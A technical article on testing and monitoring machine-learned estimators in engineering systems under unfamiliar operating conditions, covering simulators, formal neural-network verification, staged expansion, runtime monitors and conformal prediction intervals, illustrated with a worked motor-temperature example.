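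Holding out an operating condition gives some information about p(new). An engineer who holds out random rows, whole days or the latest month of the invented motor's record will measure the straight line's usual error of about 0.7 K each time, because all of these contain the same range of loads, from 0.4 to 0.7. If the engineer instead fits the line to loads below 0.6 and tests it on loads from 0.6 to 0.7, the error is 0.3 K on the training loads but averages 2.0 K on the held-out loads, where every estimate is too low. The error reaches 3.7 K at a load of 0.7. Splitting the same record by load therefore gives the engineer a clear reason to distrust the line at higher loads.

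The line would easily pass a test that held out loads from 0.5 to 0.6, because there would still be data on both sides. If the equipment will run hotter or harder than before, the most useful condition to hold out is the hottest or hardest one on record.

Each held-out condition is also only one example of a change. Suppose an engineer leaves out each of six conditions in turn and the estimator passes every time. The formula for tests with no failures then gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the chance that it fails in a seventh. Even this bound assumes that the seventh is drawn at random from the same collection, whereas operators usually choose new conditions to get something the old ones did not provide.

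Even the motor's hardest held-out test includes loads only up to 0.7. At full load, the line's error is 19.5 K, five times the worst error in that test. No split of the record could have measured this error, because the record contains no data at full load.

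## What can be tested beyond the recorded conditions?

If the motor's recorded loads stop at 0.7, an engineer has to get evidence about full load from another source. This can be a simulator, a test bench, a known physical rule, the mathematics of the network, or a closely supervised run at full load.

| Test | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How closely the estimator agrees with the simulator, in any condition | How far the simulator is from the real equipment |
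| Test rig | The error at the points measured | Other units, the real installation, slow ageing |
| Worst-case search | That a bad case exists, if the search finds one | Whether bad cases exist, if it finds none |
| Rare-event sampling | The failure rate for an assumed mix of conditions | Whether the assumed mix is right |
| Tests without true values | Whether estimates move in the right direction | How large the errors are |
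| Formal verification | That a stated property holds for every input in a stated set | Whether the estimates are accurate |
| Staged expansion | The error in each new condition reached | Conditions not yet reached, and slow changes |

### Simulators and test rigs

In a simulator test, the engineer sets a condition that the equipment has never met, computes the sensor readings and the target, and passes the readings to the estimator. The result is easy to misread because

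estimate − truth = (estimate − simulator) + (simulator − truth),

and the test measures only the first bracket. Suppose deposits have narrowed the motor's cooling channel, so its true temperature rise at full load is 120 K, but the simulator still describes a clean motor and gives 100 K. An estimator trained on simulated rows might output 99.8 K. Its error in the simulator is 0.2 K, but on the real motor it is 20.2 K.

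Training and testing on one simulator makes the first bracket small without changing the second. The test is more informative if the estimator was trained on real data, because a disagreement then shows that either the estimator or the simulator is wrong, though not which.

Engineers validate the simulator by comparing it with measurements that they did not use to adjust it. The comparison is itself uncertain. ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers, combines three sources of uncertainty in its validation standard V&V 20:

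u = √(u_numerical² + u_input² + u_measurement²).

If the simulator gives 97 K where a rig measures 100 K, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 K, then the combined uncertainty u is 3 K. The simulator's error is −3 K, give or take 3 K, or 6 K for roughly 95 per cent confidence. This result applies at the load where the rig ran. A simulator validated only at loads from 0.4 to 0.7 is, like the estimator, untested outside that range, although correct physics gives a better reason to trust it there.

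Some errors in a simulated dataset come from its general assumptions rather than from any one number. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) lists three such assumptions in N-CMAPSS, the newer of the two simulated engine datasets: every engine flies until it fails catastrophically, every engine has at least one deteriorating component, and deterioration never stops or reverses. In real fleets, most engines' records end before any failure. An estimator can do very well on N-CMAPSS without having to recognise an engine that will stay healthy or one that a mechanic has repaired.

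A test rig replaces the simulator with real hardware. The engineer mounts the component on a bench, sets the load and cooling, and fits sensors that would be too fragile or expensive to use in service. Comparing the estimator's output with the sensor readings gives its true error at the chosen settings, including error from effects that nobody thought to simulate.

The rig may still differ from the installation. In the critical heat flux study by Furlong's group, networks trained on single heated tubes were much less accurate on bundles of rods. Slow wear is also hard to reproduce on a rig. Overloading a bearing so that it fails in weeks may cause a different kind of damage from the kind that develops over years.

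### Looking for the worst case

With a simulator or a fast rig, the engineer can let a program choose the conditions. The program runs one, measures the estimator's error, changes the inputs in the direction that increases the error, and repeats.

For the motor's straight line, the true rise minus the estimate increases in both directions from a load of 0.55. A search that starts at a load of 0.6 ends at full load, where the estimate is 19.5 K too low. One that starts at 0.5 ends at zero load, where the line predicts a motor 29.5 K colder than its coolant. That is the largest error between zero and full load, but it is harmless because an idle motor can't overheat. The engineer therefore has to limit the search to dangerous errors, for example by looking for the largest underestimate when the true rise exceeds 60 K, and start it from many points.

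If the search finds a case where the estimator disagrees with the simulator, that proves the disagreement, and the engineer can repeat the case on a rig. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no such case exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that check neural networks. One set of problems concerns networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. Its designers adjusted the problems so that a simple gradient search found no violation of the grid's limits beyond the allowed tolerance. More capable tools found violations in 6 of the 69 problems. The best tool also proved that 62 others had none, which left one unsettled.

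#### Sampling rare conditions

A worst case says nothing about how often it will happen. To estimate a failure rate, the engineer can sample conditions at random, but rare ones then hardly appear. Importance sampling draws them more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over n runs.

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the error in run i is unacceptable and 0 otherwise, p is how often a condition occurs in service, and q is how often the engineer draws it. The weights are the same as in reweighting a record, but the engineer can choose q to cover every condition, including any for which a record has no rows.

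Suppose an estimator fails on 20 per cent of very hot days and never otherwise, and that one day in 1,000 is very hot. The true failure rate is 0.02 per cent. Ten thousand random runs would contain about two failures, too few for a useful estimate. If half the runs simulate very hot days instead, about 1,000 of them fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.002/10,000, or 0.02 per cent, with a relative uncertainty of about 3 per cent. Random sampling would need about 5.6 million runs for the same precision.

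The calculation depends on the figure of one day in 1,000. If the climate at a new site makes it one in 200, the failure rate is five times higher, and no number of simulated runs will reveal that. The method also misses failures in conditions that the engineer left out of q.

### Tests that need no true value

Even when nobody knows the right answer for a new condition, an engineer may know how two answers should compare. The engineer can then change an input in a way whose effect is known and check that the output changes accordingly, which software testers call metamorphic testing. If measured damage to a bearing rises and everything else stays the same, its estimated life must not rise. Estimates for a symmetrical reactor core should be symmetrical, and in any core the estimated power of all the parts must add up to the measured total.

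In one such test, the engineer keeps the load at 0.7 and slows the pump from 0.7 to 0.4, which must not make the motor cooler. This test rules out two of the four models of the motor and pump that fitted the record equally well.

| Model | Estimate with pump at 0.7 | Estimate with pump at 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load only | 47.5 K | 47.5 K | Pass |
| Half and half | 47.5 K | 31.0 K | Fail |
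| Pump only | 47.5 K | 14.5 K | Fail |
| Load heats, pump cools | 47.5 K | 59.5 K | Pass |

The engineer can run the test in seconds without measuring temperature. But the two remaining models' estimates still differ by 12 K, and the test gives no reason to prefer either model.

Comparisons over time have a similar limit. If an engine keeps flying the same routes, its estimated remaining life should fall by about ten flights for every ten flown, and an operator can check this long before the engine wears out. But an estimator that is always 30 flights too high would pass every time. The rule being checked must also be true. It would be wrong to require that remaining life never rise, for example, because it can rise when an engine moves to gentler routes.

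### Formal verification

All these tests try individual inputs and leave infinitely many others between them untested. Formal verification checks a whole set of inputs at once. The engineer specifies the set and a property the outputs should have, and a program proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. Suppose a small network estimates the motor's temperature rise as

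16 + 110·r₁ − 30·r₂, where r₁ = max(0, x − 0.4) and r₂ = max(0, x − 0.7).

The estimator fits the recorded data to within 2.3 K. The engineer wants to know whether its estimate can exceed 80 K at any load from 0.7 to 1. To check this, the verifier calculates the range of values each unit in the estimator can take over those loads, then combines the ranges assuming the worst case.

| Loads | Range of r₁ | Range of r₂ | Upper limit on the estimate |
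|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | 16 + 66 − 0 = 82 K |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.15 | 16 + 49.5 − 0 = 65.5 K |
| 0.85 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 16 + 66 − 4.5 = 77.5 K |

The limit of 82 K doesn't show whether the estimate can exceed 80 K, because it combines the largest r₁ with the smallest r₂, and these never occur at the same load. Splitting the load range in two gives a limit below 80 K for each part, so the estimate can't exceed 80 K anywhere between 0.7 and full load. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines better limits with the same kind of splitting.

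Physical reasoning put this motor's true temperature rise at full load at 91 K or more. Together with the proof, this means the network's estimate there must be at least 11 K too low. The verifier alone could not have shown this, because its proof covers only the network's output.

Engineers have used such tools on aerospace networks. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and the Swedish university KTH, used a verifier called Marabou to check whether small changes to an input could alter the result of networks that detect faults in satellites. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes work by Collins Aerospace on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou showed that the network always turns the aircraft away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also revealed unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft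 did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

Cofer explains why ordinary software checks are not a substitute. In conventional aviation software, testers measure whether their tests have exercised every part of the code. Tests can easily reach 100 per cent coverage of a neural network, but this does not reveal unintended behaviour or missing training data.

#### ForMuLA and the bearing networks

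The ForMuLA project, which EASA and Collins Aerospace completed in April 2023, applied formal methods to a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff would use the estimates on the ground. EASA links the work to its objectives for the stability of trained models. The project also tested how well the verification tools scaled to larger problems, and concluded that they needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs.

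Cofer distinguishes three kinds of unintended behaviour that such a project must rule out. Generalisation concerns inputs inside the operational design domain (ODD) but between the training points. Stability concerns small disturbances around a training point, and robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD. None of the three covers operation well outside the ODD.

Collins also turned the estimator into a public benchmark, so that anyone can try to verify it. Kirov and Rollini (2024, *Benchmark*) prepared the benchmark from data on how mechanical bearings degrade. It consists of three convolutional networks of different sizes, all trained on the same data. In each problem, a verifier has to check one of three properties.

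- **Stability** (the benchmark itself uses the word "robustness"). If chosen inputs change by at most δ, the estimated life must change by at most ε: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε. The problems disturb between 2 and 16 inputs, by 5 to 40 per cent.
- **Monotonicity.** If readings that grow with wear shift upwards, the estimated life must not rise. The shifts are between 5 and 20 per cent.
- **If-then rules.** If the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in an expected range.

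The stability and monotonicity properties are local, meaning that each covers only a region that a script builds around an input point picked at random from the test data. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues report the verifiers' results on these networks in successive years.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
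|---|---|---|
| Problems | 62 | 62 |
| Property proven | 39 | 45 |
| Property violated | 23 | 17 |
| Tools with results | 7 | 10 |
| Tools that solved all 62 | 6 | 7 |

The tools are evidently no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size. The larger number of proofs in 2026 is poor evidence that the networks improved, because changing the script's random seed produces different problems.

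A violated property means that the network broke a stated requirement, not that the verifier failed. The networks violated 37 per cent of the properties in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2026. These totals combine the three kinds of property, so they don't show whether the networks mostly reacted too strongly to small disturbances or sometimes predicted a longer life for a more worn bearing. Some violations may also be irrelevant in practice. A verifier may change each of 16 inputs independently, whereas the readings from a real bearing tend to move together, so a counterexample can be a combination that no bearing would produce.

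In the 2026 results, two tools each did well at only one of two tasks, finding counterexamples or proving properties. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found counterexamples to all 17 false properties but proved only one of the 45 true ones. CORA, which calculates a region containing all possible outputs, proved all 45 true properties but found no counterexamples to the 17 false ones.

The regions are small compared with an operating envelope. Suppose a network has 400 inputs and the engineer disturbs 16 of them, leaving the other 384 exactly as they were in one recorded case. If each of the 16 may vary over a tenth of its range, the region contains only one part in 10¹⁶ of their possible combinations. Testing 62 such regions can reveal faults, but it can't show that the network behaves well throughout the envelope. The if-then rules can cover more of the envelope, depending on how wide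 their input ranges are.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On a set of 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, the best tool in 2026 found 36 violations, no tool proved any property, and nine problems remained unresolved.

#### Errors in the proofs

Verification tools can be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 problems from a collection designed to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN produced a counterexample for every one, but CORA reported 18 of the properties as proven. Kaulen and colleagues accepted both sets of answers when they scored the contest with no allowance for rounding, but counted CORA's 18 as wrong when they added a small allowance. On the 2026 version, even the overall winner gave one wrong answer in 60.

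Many proofs assume the network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the stated conditions exactly. They acknowledge that the verdict in cases very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. For an estimator on an aircraft, the engineer also has to show that the version on board behaves like the one in the proof.

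#### Stable and monotone, but wrong

Stability and monotonicity both compare one output of a network with another, so a network can have both and still be inaccurate. A network that outputs 100 flights for every engine is perfectly stable, and it is monotone in the benchmark's sense because its estimate never rises with wear. Adding 30 flights to every estimate of a good network makes it dangerously optimistic without affecting either property.

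An estimator can also be too stable. Some batteries suddenly lose capacity late in life, and an estimator that responds slowly to its inputs would miss the drop.

Henry and colleagues' engine model is a measured example. It first estimates the health of each engine component from 13 sensor averages per flight, then converts health into a damage score from 0 to 1, and finally converts damage into remaining flights. The last step can never give a longer life for greater damage, and it gives zero flights when any component's score reaches 1. These properties come from the structure of the model, so they hold for any data. (The team designed the model so that formal verification would be possible but did not carry it out.)

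They then left each of the nine simulated fault datasets out of training in turn. For eight of them, the root-mean-square error was between 10 and 13 flights. For the ninth, in which only the fan deteriorated, it was 19.6 flights, and the model overestimated the engines' remaining life. The sensor averages contain too little information about the fan, so the damage score rose only part of the way as the engines approached failure. Monotonicity did not help, because it links remaining life to estimated damage, not real damage. The estimates still ranked the flights in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but a decision to remove an engine depends on the actual number of flights left.

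To get from stability to accuracy, the engineer needs two more pieces of evidence. For a new condition x and the nearest recorded condition x₀,

error at x ≤ change in the estimate from x₀ to x + error at x₀ + change in the true value from x₀ to x.

Verification can bound only the change in the estimate between a recorded condition x₀ and a new one. A test on the record gives the error at x₀, and a physical limit on the slope has to bound the change in the true value. For the motor's straight line at a load of 0.75, the estimate changes by 5.5 K, the error at x₀ is 1.5 K, and the true value changes by at most 10 K, so the error at 0.75 is at most 17 K. This bound is loose, since the actual error is 3.3 K, but it holds without any measurement at 0.75 if the slope limit is right.

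Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method for bounding a network's error on unseen data by proof instead of statistics. Any such bound requires an assumption about the true values between the measured points, because the network's formula contains no information about those values.

A verifier can prove an estimator's accuracy directly when the right answer is available for every input. The 2026 competition included networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. The database supplies the correct location of every record, so the verifiers could check that the prediction error stays within limits. For a motor or a bearing, the closest substitute is a physical formula, and a proof would show that the estimator agrees with the formula.

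### Going a little further each time

Flight test crews approach new conditions in steps and measure the true value at each step. One danger at high speed is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that can grow until the structure breaks. The crew flies slightly faster than before and disturbs the structure, and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. They compare the result with their prediction and decide whether the next speed is safe. If the vibration dies away more slowly than expected, they stop the tests until they understand why.

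*Distilling the Verification Process for Prognostics Algorithms* (Roychoudhury, Saxena and colleagues, 2013) also proposes verifying life estimators in stages, but its stages follow the maturity of the algorithm. Staged expansion instead changes the operating conditions from one stage to the next.

The Vermont Yankee reactor is a well-documented example of staged expansion. In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed the boiling-water plant to raise its thermal power by 20 per cent, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. One concern was the steam dryer, a large metal assembly at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam. At another plant, Quad Cities 2 in Illinois, the dryer had broken in 2002, within months of a similar power increase. Stronger steam flow had produced pressure pulses that no one had reason to expect from years of operation at the old power.

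The NRC wrote the steps and stopping rules into Vermont Yankee's licence.

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| During every increase above the old limit | Check 32 strain gauges on the steam pipes every hour |
| At 105, 110 and 115 per cent of the old limit | Hold for 24 hours, inspect the plant, evaluate the dryer and send the result to the NRC |
| Before leaving each of these levels | Wait 96 hours after the NRC confirms receipt |
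| If any vibration peak exceeds the limit curve | Return to a power at which it does not, and resolve the uncertainty before going higher |
| At the next three refuellings | Inspect the dryer visually |

The operator had to submit the limit curve before the first increase. But if readings approached or exceeded the limit during the increases, the licence allowed the operator to re-establish the curve from new strain-gauge data, so the limit could still change after engineers had seen the readings. The plant always had a known safe condition to return to.

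Even here, the measurement was partly indirect. The gauges were on the pipes, and engineers used an acoustic model to calculate the stress in the dryer from the gauge readings. An error in that model could have made the limit curve wrong. The visual inspections were a direct check, but they came only after months of operation.

The same approach can test a learned estimator if the engineer installs a temporary sensor to measure the quantity it estimates. For the motor, the engineer could raise the load in steps of 0.05 and withdraw approval of the estimator at the first step where its error exceeds 3 K.

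| Load | Measured rise | Straight-line estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 49.0 K | 47.5 K | 1.5 K |
| 0.75 | 56.3 K | 53.0 K | 3.3 K |
| 0.80 | 64.0 K | 58.5 K | 5.5 K |

The estimator fails at 0.75, while the motor is still far below its full-load temperature. The motor can keep running because the temporary sensor now protects it, and each further step adds data for a better estimator.

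The motor needs its own stopping rule. If the slope limit of 200 K per unit load holds, the temperature rise at a load of 0.75 can be at most 59 K. A higher reading would mean that the physical assumption is wrong, perhaps because the coolant has begun to boil, and the engineer should reduce the load whatever the estimator predicts.

Steps work well for a target that responds within minutes or hours. They can't reveal deposits that take two years to form, and a test on one motor doesn't show how other motors differ. They are least useful for testing estimates of remaining life. An airline can move one engine to hotter routes, but it won't know how many flights the engine had left until the engine wears out. Until then, it can measure wear at inspections and check whether the wear grows as fast as the estimator implies.

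## What protects the system when the estimator meets unfamiliar conditions in service?

Tests can't cover every condition that equipment will meet, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate check during operation that determines whether the equipment may use the estimator's output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. Some check that the equipment is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to operate in. Others compare the inputs with the training data, or examine the model's internal states or outputs.

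### What each monitor can detect

The simplest monitor checks that each input is within its permitted range. In the invented motor's record, pump speed always equalled load. A monitor that takes its ranges from that record rejects full load but accepts a load of 0.7 with a pump speed of 0.4, because each value is within its own range. If the ODD also lists dependencies between inputs, the monitor can reject that combination too, for example by requiring the pump speed to stay within 0.05 of the load.

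An engineer who doesn't know the dependencies can measure the distance from the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x is the list of current inputs, m is their average in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each input varied and which inputs varied together. Suppose the recorded pump speed typically differed from the load by 0.01. When the load is 0.7, the ordinary distance between the inputs and their average is 0.21 whether the pump runs at 0.7 or at 0.4. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.7 at a pump speed of 0.7 and 30 at 0.4, so the slow pump stands out clearly.

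The formula treats the training data as one cloud, which can hide a gap in the middle. If the motor had run only at loads of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 1.0, the average load would be 0.6. A load of 0.6 would have a distance of zero, although the nearest row would be 0.3 away. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded rows avoids this problem, but the monitor has to store those rows.

Several estimators trained on the same record can also serve as a monitor that raises an alarm when their estimates differ too much. When the pump slows to 0.4, the estimates from the four motor models that fitted the record equally well range from 14.5 to 59.5 K. At full load with the pump at full speed, all four give 80.5 K, so the monitor would raise no alarm even though they are 19.5 K too low. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh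 and Bilbis, 2026) makes the same point about groups of neural networks, whose disagreement reveals a new condition only if the networks happen to extrapolate differently.

A physical model gives an independent check on the estimator. Physical reasoning put the motor's full-load temperature rise at 91 K or more, so a monitor with this limit rejects an estimate of 80.5 K. The table shows the results of applying all four monitors to the half-and-half model, which weights load and pump speed equally.

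| Monitor | Full load, pump at full speed | Load 0.7, pump slowed to 0.4 | Load 0.6, cooling channel narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each input | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Mahalanobis distance | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Disagreement among the four models | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Physical lower limit | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

None of these monitors detects deposits that narrow the cooling channel. A clogged motor runs hotter than a clean one at the same load and pump speed, so any monitor that calculates its result only from these inputs gives the same result for both. Telling them apart requires another measurement, such as the coolant temperature at the outlet. Less coolant flows through a clogged channel, so it leaves hotter than a physical model of the clean motor predicts.

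### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, tested ODD monitoring in flight on a six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network on board searched camera images of the landing site for people, represented by mannequins. The network detects people instead of estimating a quantity, but an estimator's ODD monitor would work the same way.

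The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a virtual boundary around the airfield. The monitor checked these limits using flight sensors, so a damaged camera could not corrupt the readings. Six of the twelve flights broke at least one limit on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

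The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587. They then calculated precision (the share of detections that were real) and recall (the share of mannequins that the network found).

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Labelled images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. The size of the improvement depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the operational design domain (ODD), so it doesn't predict the benefit in ordinary service. Inside the ODD, the network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, and an ODD monitor gives no warning of those misses. The team filtered the images after the flights, and the monitor wasn't connected to the autopilot, so the tests don't show how an aircraft would respond to an alarm during a landing.

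For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Height, speed and camera angle stayed within their limits, so those checks would have accepted the blurred images. A second monitor measured four properties of each image. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of contrast) were much the same with and without the tape, but the score for sharp edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. An engineer monitoring an estimator also has to choose properties that the likely faults will change. For instance, a stuck sensor can show a normal value, but it can be detected because the value has stopped varying.

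*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a follow-up project that derives both the test scenarios and the monitor from one formal model of the operational design domain. This keeps the two consistent, but a parameter missing from the model will be missing from both.

### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 90 per cent. Conformal prediction can add one to any estimator:

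1. Fit the estimator to part of the record.
2. Apply it to n other rows, the calibration rows, and note the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.9 · (n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. In service, report the estimate plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration rows, q is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee requires the old and new rows to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even for a poor estimator, but its interval will be wide.

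For the motor's straight line, q is about 1.1 K. At full load the interval runs from 79.4 to 81.6 K, while the true rise is 100 K. The guarantee doesn't apply there because no calibration row came from full load.

Even at familiar loads, the interval's 90 per cent coverage is only an average. The line's misses all occur at loads below 0.415 or above 0.685, and at the highest recorded loads the interval misses every time.

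Intervals that are reliable on average can be unreliable for individual batteries. In *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises*, Liu (2026) calculated 90 per cent intervals for the state of health of 124 cells. When the cells were split at random, the intervals contained the true value 90.6 per cent of the time overall. But coverage was below 85 per cent for 28 per cent of the cells, and typically 64 per cent for the worst cell in a split. With training cells from 2017 and test cells from a 2018 batch that had a different charging protocol, overall coverage fell to 79.9 per cent. On cells of another chemistry, it was 28.6 per cent.

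Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of calculating 95 per cent intervals on seven engineering datasets. In familiar conditions, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of true values on every dataset. They then tested all 12 methods on harder shifts in conditions, such as a power plant on its hottest days, an engine with a new kind of fault, and an air-quality sensor in its first winter. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent, and no method was systematically better than the others.

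The width of a prediction interval is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar conditions. *SteelAgent* (2026) estimates the strength of steel, and its 90 per cent intervals covered 91.0 per cent of randomly held-out samples but only 37.6 per cent when all the data from one source were held out. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals across the tests. Lawal and colleagues found that intervals from tree-based models stop changing beyond the training range. Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the data, but sometimes reached full coverage only with intervals twice as wide as the target's whole range.

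#### Weighted versions

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration rows that resemble the new conditions. The weights are the same ratios, p_new(x)/p_record(x), that importance weighting uses in training. If the new row has a weight of 1 and calibration row i has weight wᵢ and error sᵢ, then q is the smallest t for which

Σ wᵢ (over rows with sᵢ ≤ t) ≥ 0.9 · (Σ wᵢ + 1).

If the calibration weights add up to less than 9, no t is large enough and the method gives an infinite interval, which is in effect no answer. This is the correct result for the motor at full load, where every weight is zero.

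This version restores the guarantee if only the inputs have shifted, the record covers the new conditions and the weights are exact. In the harder tests by Lawal and colleagues, it gave no answer for 85 per cent of points on average, and for 98 per cent on the five datasets that required extrapolation. In the other two datasets, the relation between inputs and target had changed, so the guarantee doesn't hold. If the average counts each dataset equally, this version must have given answers for about half the points in those two.

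Liu weighted calibration cells by their similarity to the test cell. This raised coverage of the worst cell from 64 to 69 per cent in the random splits, but reduced coverage under the new charging protocol. Liu concludes that the number of different batteries in the calibration data limits the improvement, and that more cycles from the same batteries would not help.

#### Adaptive versions

Adaptive methods use each true value as it arrives. One common rule changes the miss rate α for which the method builds its next interval:

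α_next = α_now + γ · (0.1 − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Over T true values, the average miss rate then differs from 10 per cent by at most 0.91/(0.01 · T), whatever happens to the equipment.

This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it takes effect slowly. The miss rate could still be 19 per cent after 1,000 true values, and it takes about 10,000 to guarantee a rate below 11 per cent. The rule also reacts only after a miss, and it sometimes reaches its average miss rate by making intervals infinitely wide for a while.

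A simpler approach is to recalculate the errors over a sliding window. *Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting* (2026) does this for batteries, but its calibration errors come from simulated cells cycled under the same conditions as the original training cells, so they don't measure how the estimator performs on real cells in new conditions.

### Adjusting uncertainty without true values

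In *MoRF-AST*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust an estimator's stated uncertainty using only the history of its sensor readings. Their estimator works out the bending moments across a bridge deck from sensors at 40 places. They trained it on a mixture of nine kinds of traffic and tested it separately on eight of them, ranging from restricted loads to overloaded lorries.

The method estimates a single number a, the strength of recent responses relative to those in training (as a ratio of variances). If a is between 0.8 and 1.25, the uncertainty stays as it was. Otherwise, the method multiplies the variance of each pattern of deformation by

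a(1 + ρ)/(1 + aρ),

where ρ is how much the sensors reveal about that pattern. If the variance of the responses has doubled (a = 2), the stated variance also doubles for a pattern the sensors can't detect at all (ρ = 0) but rises by only 5 per cent for a well-measured one (ρ = 10). The estimate itself doesn't change.

Feng and colleagues measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage for intervals from 10 to 90 per cent. The adjustment reduced this gap from 5.4 to 2.4 percentage points across the eight kinds of traffic. With a history of only about 25 traffic events, the gap was still 2.6 points.

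The same adjustment made two other models worse. The gap grew from 13.5 to 15.4 points for a group of ten networks, and from 8.4 to 10.2 for a mixture model. Under heavy traffic the adjustment widens the intervals, but those models' intervals were already too wide. An engineer therefore needs true values to determine whether a model tends to be overconfident or too cautious before applying the adjustment.

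All the results come from one simulated bridge whose structure never changed. Feng and colleagues warn that structural damage or a faulty sensor could cause both the estimator and the adjustment to fail, and that good average coverage is weak evidence of good coverage for extreme loads.

### A fault or a new operating condition?

Unusual readings may mean that the equipment is running in a new condition and may only need a better estimator, or that something has broken and needs repair. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on healthy data to rebuild each kind of sensor signal from the others. A change in load should alter all the signals consistently, while a fault should break the relation between them and increase the reconstruction error.

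The test used an electric motor with one broken rotor bar, after training only on healthy data at no load and quarter load. Each score is the chance that a faulty sample has a larger error than a healthy one at the same load, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Load (not in training) | Each signal rebuilt from the others | Best single kind of sensor | All signals merged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
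| 50% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The method that rebuilds signals from one another helped most at high loads, but at full load it was only slightly better than guessing. Even when the training data included full load, it scored only 0.73 there, so some of the difficulty comes from the fault itself. The other two methods scored below 0.5 at full load, so they usually rated the healthy motor as more suspicious than the broken one.

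Errors also change with the operating condition even when nothing is wrong. On a second motor, the method scored at least 0.86 at each speed separately but only 0.68 when one threshold covered all speeds. The method therefore keeps a separate average μ and spread σ of the errors for each condition and raises an alarm when an error exceeds μ + κσ, where κ is chosen in advance. It updates μ and σ with errors well below the alarm level, so the threshold follows gradual changes.

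This procedure assumes that the operating condition is known and that the machine is healthy just after every change of condition. If a heavier load breaks something immediately, the method can learn the broken state as normal. A fault that grows slowly enough could also raise the threshold as it grows. Sensor data alone don't show whether a change in the readings comes from the new condition or from a fault, so an inspection at the first run in a new condition is worthwhile.

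### False alarms and late answers

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a monitor that checks one reading a second will raise about 86 false alarms over a day's 86,400 readings. If a real problem occurs once a month, operators will face roughly 2,600 false alarms for each real one, and they will soon stop paying attention.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 32 years if readings were independent. Readings a second apart usually aren't, because one harmless gust or voltage dip can affect many consecutive readings. Measuring the true rate requires long recordings of normal operation.

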